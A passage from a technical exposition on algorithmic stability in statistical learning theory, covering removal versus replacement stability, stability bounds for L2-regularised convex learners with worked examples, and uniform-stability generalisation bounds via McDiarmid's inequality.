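R ≤ R_emp + √((M² + 6Mn(β₁ + β₂))/(2nδ))

This is the correct version of Theorem 11 for removal. If we work with replacement from the start, we need no triangle inequality and get

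R ≤ R_emp + √((M² + 6Mnβ_rep)/(2nδ))

The constant is 6 instead of 12, and one stability number is enough, because of the step in the proof of Lemma 9 where we put c into the training set and took it out again. Replacing an example doesn't change the sample size, so a bound on changes at the replaced example also bounds changes at fresh examples, up to a factor of 2. The step fails with removal, because putting c into a training set of n examples makes one of n + 1.

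The table compares the rules so far, with M = 1, and adds two that Mukherjee and colleagues use. One memorises at every sample size. The other predicts the same label for every input, and that label depends on whether n is even or odd.

| Rule | β₁ | β₂ | β_rep | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on training inputs, wrong elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with all predictions flipped when n is odd | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 or −1 |
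| Predictions set by the sum of the inputs | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 or −1/2 |
| One label everywhere, set by the parity of n | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three rows β_rep equals β₁ + β₂, so the inequality between them can't be improved in general. The first row is the reverse of the second. A memorising rule has perfect hypothesis stability, and its leave-one-out error of 1 matches its true error, but its training error is useless as an estimate of the true error. So neither β₁ nor β₂ is enough alone.

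In the last row, by contrast, the training error always equals the true error, but both removal quantities are as large as they can be, because the rule behaves differently on n and n − 1 examples. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) explains that removal stability, unlike replacement stability, also requires continuity in the sample size. When both measure the change at the same fresh point, replacement stability is at most twice removal stability, but the converse fails. Few practical procedures depend on the parity of n, and for the rest the choice between the two forms is mostly a matter of which is easier to calculate.

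Devroye and Wagner's older route to the training error, which they used for nearest neighbours, is also correct for removal. Bousquet and Elisseeff quote its general form and remark that it has worse constants than their own:

E[(R − R_emp)²] ≤ 2E[(R − R_loo)²] + 2Mβ₂

To prove it, Mukherjee and colleagues split R − R_emp into R − R_loo and R_loo − R_emp. The square of a sum is at most twice the sum of the squares. The difference R_loo − R_emp is never larger than M, so its square is at most M times its size, and its size averages at most β₂. Since the expected squared error of R_loo is at most M²/(2n) + 3Mβ₁, the old route gives

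E[(R − R_emp)²] ≤ M²/n + 6Mβ₁ + 2Mβ₂

The old route gives a bound in which the coefficient of β₁ is twice as large as in the repaired bound, but the coefficient of β₂ is a third smaller. It is tighter when β₂ > 3β₁ + M/(2n), as with nearest-neighbour rules on noisy labels.

### The replacement form and randomised training

In 2005, Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil adopted the replacement form as their definition of pointwise hypothesis stability. They kept the constant 12 in the theorem, which is valid, but Lemma 9 allows 6. The smaller constant matters when the stability term dominates the bound. With M = 1, n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and β_rep = 1/n, the bound is 0.114 with 12 and 0.084 with 6.

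Their main purpose was to cover procedures that use random numbers, such as a neural network that starts from random weights. They represent all the randomness by a variable r, which is independent of the data, and define random pointwise hypothesis stability as

E|ℓ(S, r; z_i) − ℓ(S^i, r; z_i)| ≤ β

where the expectation now runs over r too. Both models use the same r. If each run drew its own random numbers, the comparison would mix the effect of the example with the effect of the new draw. For a given r, the model can depend on the order of the examples, which breaks the renaming steps in the proof of Lemma 9. Repairing them costs a factor of 4 in the expected squared gap, and the bound on the gap comes out exactly twice as large as the one for replacement above:

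R ≤ R_emp + √((2M² + 12Mnβ)/(nδ))

They apply this to subbagging, which trains the same base method on many random subsets of p examples each and averages the predictions. Replacing z_i affects only the subsets that contain it, and a subset contains it with probability p/n. If the loss changes by at most B times the change in the prediction, and γ_p is the stability of the base method's predictions on p examples, the average has stability at most Bγ_p · p/n. Suppose predictions and targets lie between 0 and 1 and the loss is the absolute error, so B = M = 1. Even if the base method is as unstable as possible (γ_p = 1), subsets of 10 examples out of 10,000 give a stability of 0.001, and the gap is at most 0.35 with probability 90%. With subsets of 100 the bound is above 1. A small gap makes sense when each model trains on only 10 of the 10,000 examples, but it doesn't mean that such a model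 predicts well.

Bagging draws n examples with replacement, so each training set contains about 63.2% of the distinct examples. For large n, the stability is roughly 0.632B times the stability of the base method on 0.632n examples. If the base method's stability is c/n for a constant c, the two factors of 0.632 cancel, and for B = 1 bagging has no effect on the bound. Elisseeff and colleagues find the same for k nearest neighbours, and note that Breiman's experiments had also shown no benefit from bagging in that case. They say that their bounds do not show that bagging improves predictions.

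### When the formula with 12 is right after all

Suppose that a single number β bounds both β₁ and β₂. Then 6Mn(β₁ + β₂) is at most 12Mnβ, and the repaired bound becomes

R ≤ R_emp + √((M² + 12Mnβ)/(2nδ))

This is the 2002 formula with β in place of β₂. It is correct whenever the stability argument gives the same bound on the change in loss at the deleted example and at a fresh one. Uniform stability does this because it bounds the change at every example. So does any proof that bounds how far the parameters move. If deleting an example moves w by at most t, whatever the sample, then a ρ-Lipschitz loss changes by at most ρt at any example, deleted or fresh. The standard proof for L2-regularised learners with a convex Lipschitz loss has this form.

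Some later papers still repeat the uncorrected statement. Charles and Papailiopoulos (2017), in *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima*, define pointwise hypothesis stability by removal and restate the theorem with β₂ alone. The survey *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) also repeats the 2002 theorem. *Stacking and stability* (2019) uses the replacement definition instead.

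*On the Effectiveness of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2022) shows why the mistake is often harmless. It quotes the removal form of the theorem with β₂ alone, which is false in general. But its stability proof bounds the distance between the parameter vectors learned before and after the deletion, for every sample and every deleted example, and then multiplies by the Lipschitz constant. The resulting bound therefore holds for β₁ as well as β₂, and the constant 12 is correct there, given the paper's other assumptions. A proof that uses something special about the deleted example, for instance that the model fits it almost perfectly both before and after the deletion, can bound β₂ without bounding β₁. The formula then needs a separate bound on the change in loss at fresh examples.

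## 2002–2014: why an L2 penalty makes a model stable

For a Lipschitz loss, we can prove stability by bounding how far the parameters move when we delete one example. An L2 penalty gives such a bound whenever the loss is convex. Bousquet and Elisseeff proved this in 2002 for a large family of learners, and the 2014 textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David has a short proof that several lecture courses follow.

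### Flat minima

A loss can be convex and Lipschitz and still give an unstable model. Suppose each example is a number z, the model is a single number w, and the loss is |w − z|, which is Lipschitz with ρ = 1. If 51 of 101 examples are 0 and the other 50 are 1, the training error is lowest at w = 0. Replacing one of the zeros with a 1 moves the minimiser to w = 1, and the loss on the removed zero rises from 0 to 1. The same would happen with a million and one examples split as evenly. Between w = 0 and w = 1 the training error has slope 1/101, and the replacement changes it to −1/101. Zhao describes the general problem as a nearly flat valley, where a small change to one term of the sum can move the minimiser a long way.

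Adding the penalty λw² with λ = 0.1 leaves the minimiser for the original examples at 0. After the replacement, the training error falls with slope 1/101 as w rises from 0, but the penalty rises with slope 2λw. The two slopes cancel at w = 1/(2λ · 101), which is about 0.05. Replacing one example changes the objective's slope by only about 1/n, and the penalty's slope grows with distance from 0, so the minimiser can't move far.

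### Deleting one example

The general proof compares two minimisers. Let u minimise F_S, and let v minimise F_{S∖i}, the objective without z_i but with the factor 1/n kept. The penalty is the same in both, so the objectives differ by one term:

F_S(w) = F_{S∖i}(w) + ℓ(w; z_i)/n

On the full objective, v is worse than u by

F_S(v) − F_S(u) = [F_{S∖i}(v) − F_{S∖i}(u)] + (ℓ(v; z_i) − ℓ(u; z_i))/n

The square bracket is zero or negative, because v minimises F_{S∖i}. Dropping it leaves

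F_S(v) − F_S(u) ≤ (ℓ(v; z_i) − ℓ(u; z_i))/n

The 1/n arises because the other n − 1 losses and the penalty, which may all differ between u and v, can't be lower in total at u than at v.

For a bound in the other direction, recall that F_S is strongly convex with constant 2λ when the loss is convex. Since u is its minimiser, F_S(v) − F_S(u) ≥ λ‖v − u‖². The Lipschitz assumption gives ℓ(v; z_i) − ℓ(u; z_i) ≤ ρ‖v − u‖. Putting the three inequalities together,

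λ‖v − u‖² ≤ ρ‖v − u‖/n

and dividing by ‖v − u‖ gives

‖v − u‖ ≤ ρ/(λn)

By the Lipschitz assumption again, the loss at any example changes by at most ρ²/(λn). One factor of ρ bounds the deleted example's effect on the parameters, and the other bounds the effect of that parameter change on the loss.

This bound holds for every sample and at every example, so it is the only stability value needed in the corrected form of Bousquet and Elisseeff's Theorem 11. The bound doesn't contain d, the number of parameters. It also doesn't contain w0, the centre of the penalty, so centring the penalty on a pretrained model gives the same stability bound as centring it on zero.

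The step that uses the optimality of v is easy to leave out. *Stability of decision trees and logistic regression* (Arsov, Pavlovski and Kocarev, 2019) gives a bound of this type for L2-regularised logistic regression, but its proof applies a Lipschitz constant to the sum of all n losses plus the penalty. That constant generally grows with n, which cancels the 1/n. The result is right if the constant is for the loss on a single example, as it is above.

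### Halving the constant

So far we have used the strong convexity of F_S only. F_{S∖i} has the same penalty, so it is also strongly convex with constant 2λ, and v is its minimiser:

F_{S∖i}(u) − F_{S∖i}(v) ≥ λ‖v − u‖²

Add this to the matching inequality for F_S. On the left, everything cancels except the term for z_i, which leaves

2λ‖v − u‖² ≤ (ℓ(v; z_i) − ℓ(u; z_i))/n

The distance is therefore at most ρ/(2λn), and the stability is at most ρ²/(2λn), half the previous bound. The penalty matters here because deleting an example leaves it unchanged. When the curvature comes from the data, deleting an example can reduce it, which is why *Beyond Lipschitz* (2022) gives the leave-one-out objective a separate and possibly smaller constant.

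If the loss is differentiable, there is a quicker way to the same constant. Sutherland (2023), in *Stability, Regularization, and Convex Problems*, proves that any point x is within ‖∇f(x)‖/μ of the minimiser of f, if f is strongly convex with constant μ. At v the gradient of F_{S∖i} is zero, so the gradient of F_S there is just ∇ℓ(v; z_i)/n, whose length is at most ρ/n. Dividing by 2λ gives ρ/(2λn). With the roles of u and v exchanged, the same argument gives

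‖v − u‖ ≤ ‖∇ℓ(u; z_i)‖/(2λn)

We can compute the right-hand side from the trained model without retraining. If the gradient at an example is zero, deleting that example does not change the model. Zero gradients are common in support vector machines, which combine an L2 penalty with the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y w·x) for labels y = ±1. Every example with y w·x > 1 has zero loss and zero gradient.

Bousquet and Elisseeff's Theorem 22 has the halved constant too. It covers kernel methods, which are linear models in a feature space that may have infinitely many dimensions. The kernel k(x, x′) is the inner product of the features of x and x′. Suppose the loss is convex in the prediction and changes by at most σ times the change in the prediction, and suppose k(x, x) ≤ κ² for every x. Then a learner with penalty λ‖f‖² has uniform stability

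β ≤ σ²κ²/(2λn)

A prediction changes by at most κ times the distance that the parameters move, so ρ = σκ and the bound is again ρ²/(2λn). Their proof moves u and v a fraction t of the way towards each other. Neither can improve on its own objective by moving, and convexity ensures that the n − 1 shared losses don't increase in total. What remains is

2t(1 − t)‖v − u‖² ≤ tρ‖v − u‖/(λn)

Dividing by t and letting t go to 0 gives ‖v − u‖ ≤ ρ/(2λn).

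The bound cannot be improved in general, because some learners reach it. One example is the hinge loss with w0 = 0, inputs no longer than R, and λ > R²/2. The penalty keeps |w·x| below 1 for every input, so each loss is 1 − y w·x and the minimiser is Σ y_j x_j/(2λn). Deleting an example of length R moves the minimiser by exactly R/(2λn) and raises the loss at that example by exactly R²/(2λn). This increase equals the bound because ρ = R here.

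The only property of the penalty that the proof uses is strong convexity, so *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) states the result for any strongly convex penalty. If the whole objective is μ-strongly convex, the two-sided argument gives a stability bound of ρ²/(μn). Bousquet and Elisseeff treat one such case, in which the learner returns a probability distribution over models and the penalty is λ times the relative entropy of that distribution to a fixed reference distribution. The stability is then at most M²/(λn), where M bounds the loss of each model.

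### Replacing instead of deleting

The textbook constant of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David is 2ρ²/(λn), four times as large. They replace z_i with a fresh example z′ instead of deleting it. If v is now the minimiser for the altered sample, two terms of the objective differ:

λ‖v − u‖² ≤ (ℓ(v; z_i) − ℓ(u; z_i))/n + (ℓ(u; z′) − ℓ(v; z′))/n ≤ 2ρ‖v − u‖/n

So ‖v − u‖ ≤ 2ρ/(λn). One factor of 2 comes from the additional term introduced by replacing an example. The other arises because the proof uses the strong convexity of only one objective. Zhang uses the strong convexity of both in *Stability, regularization, and generalization* and gets half the textbook constant.

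The published constants are hard to compare directly because many authors write the penalty as (λ/2)‖w‖². *Stability* (Livni, 2021) does this, and Sutherland equivalently multiplies λ by a penalty with strong convexity 1. The table converts all the constants to the penalty λ‖w‖².

| Source | Change to the sample | Bound as published | Bound for penalty λ‖w‖² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff | Deletion | σ²κ²/(2λn) | ρ²/(2λn) |
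| Zhang | Replacement | 2ρ²/(λn) | ρ²/(λn) |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David | Replacement | 2ρ²/(λn) | 2ρ²/(λn) |
| Livni | Replacement | 4ρ²/(λn) | 2ρ²/(λn) |
| Sutherland | Replacement | 4ρ²/(λn) | 2ρ²/(λn) |

For this learner, the stability bound for deleting one example is ρ²/(2λn). Replacing an example can be treated as two deletions, so the triangle inequality gives a bound of ρ²/(λn), the same as the direct proof.

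### The loss at a deleted example never falls

Pointwise hypothesis stability involves an absolute value, because in general the loss at z_i could rise or fall when we delete z_i. For exact minimisers it can only rise or stay the same, even if the loss is not convex. Since u minimises F_S and v minimises F_{S∖i},

F_S(u) ≤ F_S(v) and F_{S∖i}(v) ≤ F_{S∖i}(u)

Adding these inequalities and cancelling the shared terms gives ℓ(u; z_i) ≤ ℓ(v; z_i). Kearns and Ron used the same reasoning for the 0–1 loss without a penalty.

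We can therefore drop the absolute value. Averaging over the n examples and over samples gives an equality:

E|ℓ(u; z_i) − ℓ(v; z_i)| = E[R_loo] − E[R_emp]

The smallest possible β₂ is the expected leave-one-out error minus the expected training error, and the same difference on a single data set is an unbiased estimate of it. *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution* (2020) uses the expected change in loss at the left-out example, without the absolute value. For exact minimisers, this equals the smallest β₂.

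The equality depends on exact minimisation. If training stops within ε of the minimum of each objective, the same addition shows only that deleting an example lowers the loss on it by at most 2nε. With n = 50,000 and ε = 0.00001, that bound is 1. Neural network training is not guaranteed to come even that close to a global minimum, so for networks the equality is at best a guide.

The distance bound also needs accurate optimisation, though the penalty helps. In an exercise, Livni uses strong convexity to bound how far an approximate minimiser is from the exact one. For F_S the distance is at most √(ε/λ). This applies to both models, so the change in loss is at most

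ρ²/(2λn) + 2ρ√(ε/λ)

The optimisation error is no larger than the stability term if ε ≤ ρ²/(16λn²). For ρ = 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 100, this means bringing the objective to within about 0.00006 of its minimum.

### Dividing by n − 1

In practice, someone who leaves out an example usually averages the remaining losses over n − 1. This changes the problem slightly. The average over the other n − 1 examples equals

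(1/n) [Σ_{j≠i} ℓ(w; z_j) + the average of ℓ(w; z_j) over j ≠ i]

so it is the original average with the loss at z_i replaced by the mean loss of the others. That mean is itself convex and ρ-Lipschitz. The replacement argument applies, and the stability is at most ρ²/(λn), twice the bound for deletion with the factor 1/n kept.

Multiplying the objective by the number of examples also explains the doubling. Each example then adds a penalty term λ‖w − w0‖² along with its loss, and deleting the example removes both. *Stability Conditions for Online Learnability* (2011) analyses penalties that accumulate in this way, and its bound includes the Lipschitz constant of the removed penalty term. The squared distance is not Lipschitz on the whole space, but at the minimiser the gradient of the penalty balances the average gradient of the losses, so its norm is at most ρ.

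If we delete an example and renormalise the average loss, the loss at that example can fall. Take the loss ½(w − z)² with w0 = 0, λ = 0.5 and two examples, 10 and 9. The penalised fit is 4.75, and its loss at 9 is 9.03. If we delete the 9 and keep the factor 1/2, the fit drops to 3.33 and the loss at 9 rises to 16.06. If we renormalise by changing the factor to 1, the fit rises to 5 and the loss at 9 falls to 8. This happens because including the 9 lowers the average of the examples, and so lowers the fit slightly, even though the penalty already keeps the fit below both examples.

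### Which losses are Lipschitz

For a linear model, the loss depends on w only through the prediction w·x. If the loss changes by at most σ times the change in the prediction, and no input has norm greater than R, then ρ = σR. The hinge loss, the absolute loss |w·x − y| and the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y w·x)) all have σ = 1, so ρ = R. Scaling every input by 10 therefore multiplies the stability bound by 100 unless we also increase λ.

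Zhao's version of the theorem has no separate penalty and assumes that each loss is both strongly convex and Lipschitz. No function can be both on the whole space, since it would have to grow at least quadratically and at most linearly, so this version needs a bounded set of parameters. Regularised empirical risk minimisation avoids this conflict because the curvature comes from the penalty and the Lipschitz constant comes from the loss. The penalty's own steepness doesn't affect the bound, because the penalty cancels before we use the Lipschitz assumption.

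The loss ½(w·x − y)², whose gradient is (w·x − y)x, is Lipschitz only on a bounded region, so we need to keep the minimiser in one. One way is to minimise only over ‖w‖ ≤ B. The proof still works, and if |y| ≤ Y then ρ = R(BR + Y). Otherwise we can let the penalty confine the minimiser, as Bousquet and Elisseeff do in their Lemma 23. With w0 = 0, the minimiser u is at least as good as the zero vector, so

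λ‖u‖² ≤ F_S(u) ≤ F_S(0) ≤ Y²/2

and ‖u‖ ≤ Y/√(2λ). The same holds for v. This gives ρ = RY(1 + R/√(2λ)), which grows as the penalty weakens. For small λ, the stability bound ρ²/(2λn) is then about R⁴Y²/(4λ²n), so halving λ quadruples it.

Bousquet and Elisseeff miss this dependence in their own example for squared loss. For the loss (f(x) − y)² with targets between 0 and B, they take σ = 2B, which is right only if the predictions also lie between 0 and B, and get β ≤ 2κ²B²/(λn). This bound fails when λ = 0.01 and the sample contains 9,999 copies of the example x = 0.1, y = 1 and one example x = 1, y = 0. The copies pull the slope up to 4.97, so the prediction at x = 1 is 4.97, far outside the range of the targets. Deleting the example at x = 1 raises the slope to 5.00 and the loss at that point from 24.75 to 25.00. This change of 0.25 is about 12 times the claimed limit of 0.02 for κ = B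 = 1. With σ = 2B(1 + κ/√λ) = 22, the theorem gives a valid bound of 2.42.

On average, deletion does much less in this example. The leave-one-out error exceeds the training error by only 0.00005, because deleting any of the 9,999 copies has almost no effect. A worst-case Lipschitz constant can't reflect this, but there is an argument for squared loss that avoids the constant altogether. Call a loss smooth with constant s if its gradient changes by at most s times the distance the parameters move. For ½(w·x − y)², s = ‖x‖². A smooth loss that is never negative satisfies ‖∇ℓ‖² ≤ 2sℓ, so an example with a small loss can pull only weakly. Write g for the length of ∇ℓ(u; z_i). Smoothness and the distance bound g/(2λn) give

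ℓ(v; z_i) − ℓ(u; z_i) ≤ g²/(2λn) + sg²/(8λ²n²)

If λn ≥ 2s, the right-hand side is at most (9/8) · sℓ(u; z_i)/(λn). Averaging over examples and samples,

β₂ ≤ (9s/(8λn)) · E[R_emp]

Pointwise hypothesis stability is therefore proportional to the training error, and a model that fits its data well is more stable than the Lipschitz bound indicates. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a similar result for replacing a training example, also assuming λn ≥ 2s. Their bound on the expected gap is 48s/(λn) times the expected training error. The constant is large because several steps in the proof are rough.

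The penalty also limits how large the loss can get, which matters for any bound that contains M. For the hinge loss, F_S(0) = 1, so ‖u‖ ≤ 1/√λ and no loss exceeds 1 + R/√λ. With R = 1, M is 4.2 for λ = 0.1 and 11 for λ = 0.01.

### A worked example

Let the loss be ½(w − z)² for a single number w, with n = 100, λ = 0.1, w0 = 0 and all examples between −1 and 1. Setting the derivatives of the two objectives to zero gives

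u = Σ_j z_j/120 and v = Σ_{j≠i} z_j/119

The denominator is n + 2λn = 120 for u, which is fitted to all n examples, and n − 1 + 2λn = 119 for v, which is fitted without z_i. Therefore v − u = (u − z_i)/119 and v − z_i = (120/119)(u − z_i), so deleting an example raises its squared loss by about 1.69%.

The bound depends on ρ. Both minimisers lie between −0.833 and 0.833, and z lies between −1 and 1, so the slope w − z is at most 1.833 in absolute value and we can take ρ = 1.833. The worst-case sample has z_i = −1 and every other example equal to 1.

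| | Distance moved | Change in loss at the deleted example |
|---|---|---|
| Bound using one objective | 0.183 | 0.336 |
| Bound using both objectives | 0.092 | 0.168 |
| Exact, least favourable sample | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| Exact, average when z is −1 or 1 with equal probability | 0.0083 | 0.0084 |

Even the better bound is six times the largest possible change, because the proof uses only the penalty's curvature of 0.2. The loss has a second derivative of 1, so the total curvature is 1.2. Replacing 2λ with 1.2 in the bound gives 0.0280, against an exact value of 0.0278. The bound gets looser as the penalty weakens, because it grows like 1/λ while the exact change stays near 1/n. With λ = 0.001, the bound includes only 1/501 of the curvature. Including the curvature from the data, Λ_min, would remove most of the discrepancy but require an assumption about the data.

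For random ±1 examples, the bound is 20 times too large. The curvature again accounts for a factor of 6, and the remaining factor of 3.4 arises because the typical slope is close to 1 while ρ is 1.833. The average also agrees with the equality for exact minimisers. The expected leave-one-out error, 0.5035, exceeds the expected training error, 0.4951, by 0.0084. The expected generalisation gap is 1/120, or 0.0083, so in this example pointwise hypothesis stability predicts the gap almost exactly, although the bound is loose.

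Arsov and colleagues measured the stability of L2-regularised logistic regression on 20 examples with ten features. They estimated pointwise hypothesis stability with 30 resampled training sets and averaged the result over ten trials. The estimate was 0.14 for λ = 0.01, 0.03 for λ = 1 and 0.02 for λ = 2. It fell as λ grew, as the theory predicts, but only by a factor of 7 from the smallest λ to the largest, while the bound would fall by a factor of 200. The comparison is only qualitative, because the theorem requires a Lipschitz loss and they measured the 0–1 loss, which is not Lipschitz.

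### How strong to make the penalty

A stronger penalty makes the model more stable, but it also keeps the parameters close to w0, where the training error may be high. To balance the two effects, let w* be any fixed parameter vector with a low true error, and write D = ‖w* − w0‖. Since u minimises F_S and the penalty is never negative,

R_emp(u) ≤ F_S(u) ≤ F_S(w*) = R_emp(w*) + λD²

The vector w* does not depend on the sample, so its expected training error equals its true error. Hence E[R_emp(u)] ≤ R(w*) + λD². The expected generalisation gap is at most the replacement stability, ρ²/(λn), and adding it gives

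E[R(u)] ≤ R(w*) + λD² + ρ²/(λn)

The term λD² is the cost of the bias towards w0, and ρ²/(λn) is the cost of instability. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

λ = ρ/(D√n)

and the expected true error of u then exceeds that of w* by at most 2ρD/√n. With ρ = D = 1 and n = 10,000, the best λ is 0.01 and the excess error is at most 0.02.

Zhang gets the same 2ρD/√n. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David start from 2ρ²/(λn) and get ρD√(8/n), which is √2 times larger. For an excess error of at most ε, the smaller constant requires 4ρ²D²/ε² examples and the larger one 8ρ²D²/ε². The University of Washington notes state the result for logistic regression with inputs of norm at most 1, where ρ = 1. An excess error of 0.1 over the best w of norm at most 1 then requires 400 examples with the smaller constant or 800 with the larger. For ridge regression under similar conditions, the smoothness argument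 gives 150D²/ε², or 15,000 examples.

The formula for λ contains D, which nobody knows in advance. If the chosen λ is c times the best one, the guaranteed excess error becomes (c + 1/c)ρD/√n, so a λ that is 10 times too large or too small makes the guarantee about five times worse. In practice, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note, people choose λ by testing several values on held-out data. The formula still shows how λ should scale. If the sample grows by a factor of 100, λ should fall by a factor of 10. If a pretrained w0 is ten times closer to a good solution than zero is, λ should be ten times larger, which makes the guaranteed excess error ten times smaller.

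Sutherland also takes λ as given and works out which models the learner can compete with. The bias is no larger than the instability term for every w* with D ≤ ρ/(λ√n). If λ stays at 0.1 and ρ = 1, this radius is 1 for n = 100 but only 0.1 for n = 10,000, so the guarantee covers a smaller set of models as n grows. If λ shrinks like n^(−γ) with γ between 1/2 and 1, the radius grows and the excess error still goes to zero. For one fixed w*, the excess error goes to zero whenever λ goes to zero and λn goes to infinity.

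These guarantees all concern the expected error. At the best λ, the deletion bound ρ²/(2λn) equals ρD/(2√n), which shrinks like 1/√n. Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound on the gap that has this number under a square root, so it shrinks only like n^(−1/4). With ρ = D = 1, n = 10,000, λ = 0.01 and a loss between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most 0.01, but the bound that holds for 95% of samples is 0.78.

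## 2002–2026: uniform stability and bounds that hold with high confidence

The bound from pointwise hypothesis stability grows like 1/√δ as δ shrinks, because the condition limits only an average change. To get a milder dependence on δ, Bousquet and Elisseeff strengthened the condition. A learning procedure has uniform stability β if

|ℓ(S; z) − ℓ(S∖i; z)| ≤ β

for every sample S, every i and every example z. Since nothing in this definition is an average, β bounds both hypothesis stability and pointwise hypothesis stability. For L2-regularised learners with a convex Lipschitz loss, β = ρ²/(2λn), because the proof of that bound works sample by sample.

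### McDiarmid's inequality

Chebyshev's inequality uses only the average of a square. McDiarmid's inequality uses a worst-case condition and gives much smaller failure probabilities. Let F be a function of n independent random variables, and suppose that replacing the ith variable changes F by at most c_i, whatever the values of the others. Then

P(F − E[F] ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2ε²/Σc_i²)

If every c_i equals c, then F exceeds its mean by more than c√(n ln(1/δ)/2) with probability at most δ. Changing all n variables could move F by as much as nc, but the effects of independent variables mostly cancel, so the deviation is of order c√n. When F is the average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1, c = 1/n and the result is Hoeffding's inequality.

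Bousquet and Elisseeff apply this to F = R − R_emp. Replacing an example is a deletion followed by an addition, so it changes the loss at any example by at most 2β. The true error R therefore changes by at most 2β. In the training error, the n − 1 examples that stay change the average by at most 2β, and the swapped example changes it by at most M/n. So c = 4β + M/n. The expected gap is at most 2β, since it equals the expected effect of a replacement. With probability at least 1 − δ,

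R ≤ R_emp + 2β + (4nβ + M)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

The bound for the leave-one-out error is the same, with β in place of 2β. This proof can't replace β with an average, because McDiarmid's inequality needs a limit on the effect of changing one example that holds whatever the other n − 1 examples are.

### The two bounds for an L2 penalty

With β = ρ²/(2λn), uniform stability gives

R − R_emp ≤ ρ²/(λn) + (2ρ²/λ + M)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

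and the bound from pointwise hypothesis stability becomes

R − R_emp ≤ √((M² + 6Mρ²/λ)/(2nδ))

When the penalty is weak, the uniform bound grows like 1/(λ√n) and the pointwise bound like 1/√(λn). For n = 10,000 and ρ = M = 1:

| λ | δ | Uniform bound | Pointwise bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.037 | 0.084 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.056 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.39 | 1.75 |
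| 0.01 | 0.05 | 2.47 | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 3.75 | 5.48 |

These values apply to a support vector machine whose inputs have length at most 1. The 0–1 loss isn't useful here because it changes by either 0 or 1, so its uniform stability is 1 unless the predictions never change. Bousquet and Elisseeff instead evaluate the trained model with the hinge loss cut off at 1. This loss lies between 0 and 1, is Lipschitz with ρ = 1, and is never below the 0–1 loss, so an upper bound on its expected value also bounds the true error rate.

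Going from δ = 0.05 to δ = 0.001 multiplies the uniform bound by about 1.5 and the pointwise bound by about 7. Weakening the penalty by a factor of 10 multiplies the pointwise bound by at most √10, but it can multiply the uniform bound by nearly 10. The reason is that the uniform bound contains β√n, while the pointwise bound contains √(Mβ/δ). If we ignore the terms that don't depend on β, the two are equal at

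λ = (2/3)(ρ²/M) · δ ln(1/δ)

whatever n is. For ρ = M = 1 this is 0.1 at δ = 0.05 and 0.0046 at δ = 0.001. The pointwise bound is smaller for any λ below that value.

A bound is useful only if it is below M, which for the pointwise bound requires λ to be more than about 3ρ²/(Mnδ). At 95% confidence with n = 10,000, the pointwise bound is therefore both useful and the smaller of the two for λ between 0.006 and 0.1. At 99.9% confidence, no λ meets both conditions until n reaches about 650,000.

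### Exceptions to the worst case

Uniform stability fails if changing one training point can change the loss by more than β on even a single sample, however unlikely. Kutin and Niyogi (2002), in *Almost-Everywhere Algorithmic Stability and Generalization Error*, relaxed the condition to allow larger changes on a set of samples with small probability, and extended McDiarmid's inequality to cover these exceptions. The bound's failure probability includes the probability of this set multiplied by a factor that grows with n, so the set's probability must shrink quickly as n grows.

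Most later work kept the uniform stability condition and improved the bound. The weakness of the 2002 bound was the factor √n multiplying the stability term β. When λ is chosen to balance bias and instability, λ and β are both proportional to 1/√n. The expected gap then shrinks like 1/√n, but β√n stays constant, so the bound doesn't improve with more data. With ρ = M = 1 and λ = 1/√n, it is about 2.45 at 95% confidence for both n = 10,000 and n = 100,000,000.

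### Where the factor √n comes from

The later papers measure stability by how much the loss changes when one training example is replaced. Let γ be the largest such change at any example, so γ ≤ 2β. For L2-regularised learners, γ = ρ²/(λn).

Feldman and Vondrák (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved that for losses between 0 and 1 the gap is at most of order √((γ + 1/n) ln(1/δ)) with high probability, and its expected square is at most of order γ² + 1/n. When γ is of order 1/√n, the high-probability bound still shrinks, but only like n^(−1/4). The bound on the square suggested that the right stability term was γ itself, with no factor of √n. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, came close to this with a stability term of order γ ln(n) ln(n/δ).

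*Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) shortened the proof and explained where the 2002 argument was loose. For each i, let g_i be the average, over a fresh example that replaces z_i in the training set, of the resulting model's true error minus its loss at z_i. That model is not trained on z_i, so g_i averages to zero over z_i for any values of the other examples. By stability, the generalisation gap differs from the average of g₁, …, gₙ by at most 2γ.

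Replacing any example other than z_i changes g_i by at most 2γ, so by McDiarmid's inequality g_i deviates from its mean given z_i by about γ√n. Adding n such deviations as if they all had the same sign, then dividing by n, gives the 2002 term, γ√n. But the deviations are only weakly correlated. For two different examples i and j, we can subtract from g_i its value with example j replaced, and from g_j its value with example i replaced. This leaves the expected product of g_i and g_j unchanged, because g_i averages to zero over z_i and g_j over z_j. Each difference is at most 2γ in size, so the expected product is at most 4γ². The n² pairs therefore contribute at most 4n²γ² to the expected square of the sum, which adds a term of order nγ to the sum and γ to the average. The parts of the g_i that depend on z_i alone are independent and add the usual sampling error of order M/√n.

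### From the square to high confidence

A bound on the second moment gives only the 1/√δ dependence of Chebyshev's inequality, but a logarithmic dependence needs bounds on higher moments. Markov's inequality gives P(|X| > e‖X‖_p) ≤ e^(−p), where ‖X‖_p = (E|X|^p)^(1/p). With p = ln(1/δ), the right-hand side is δ, so a term in ‖X‖_p that grows like √p becomes a term in √ln(1/δ), and one that grows like p becomes a term in ln(1/δ).

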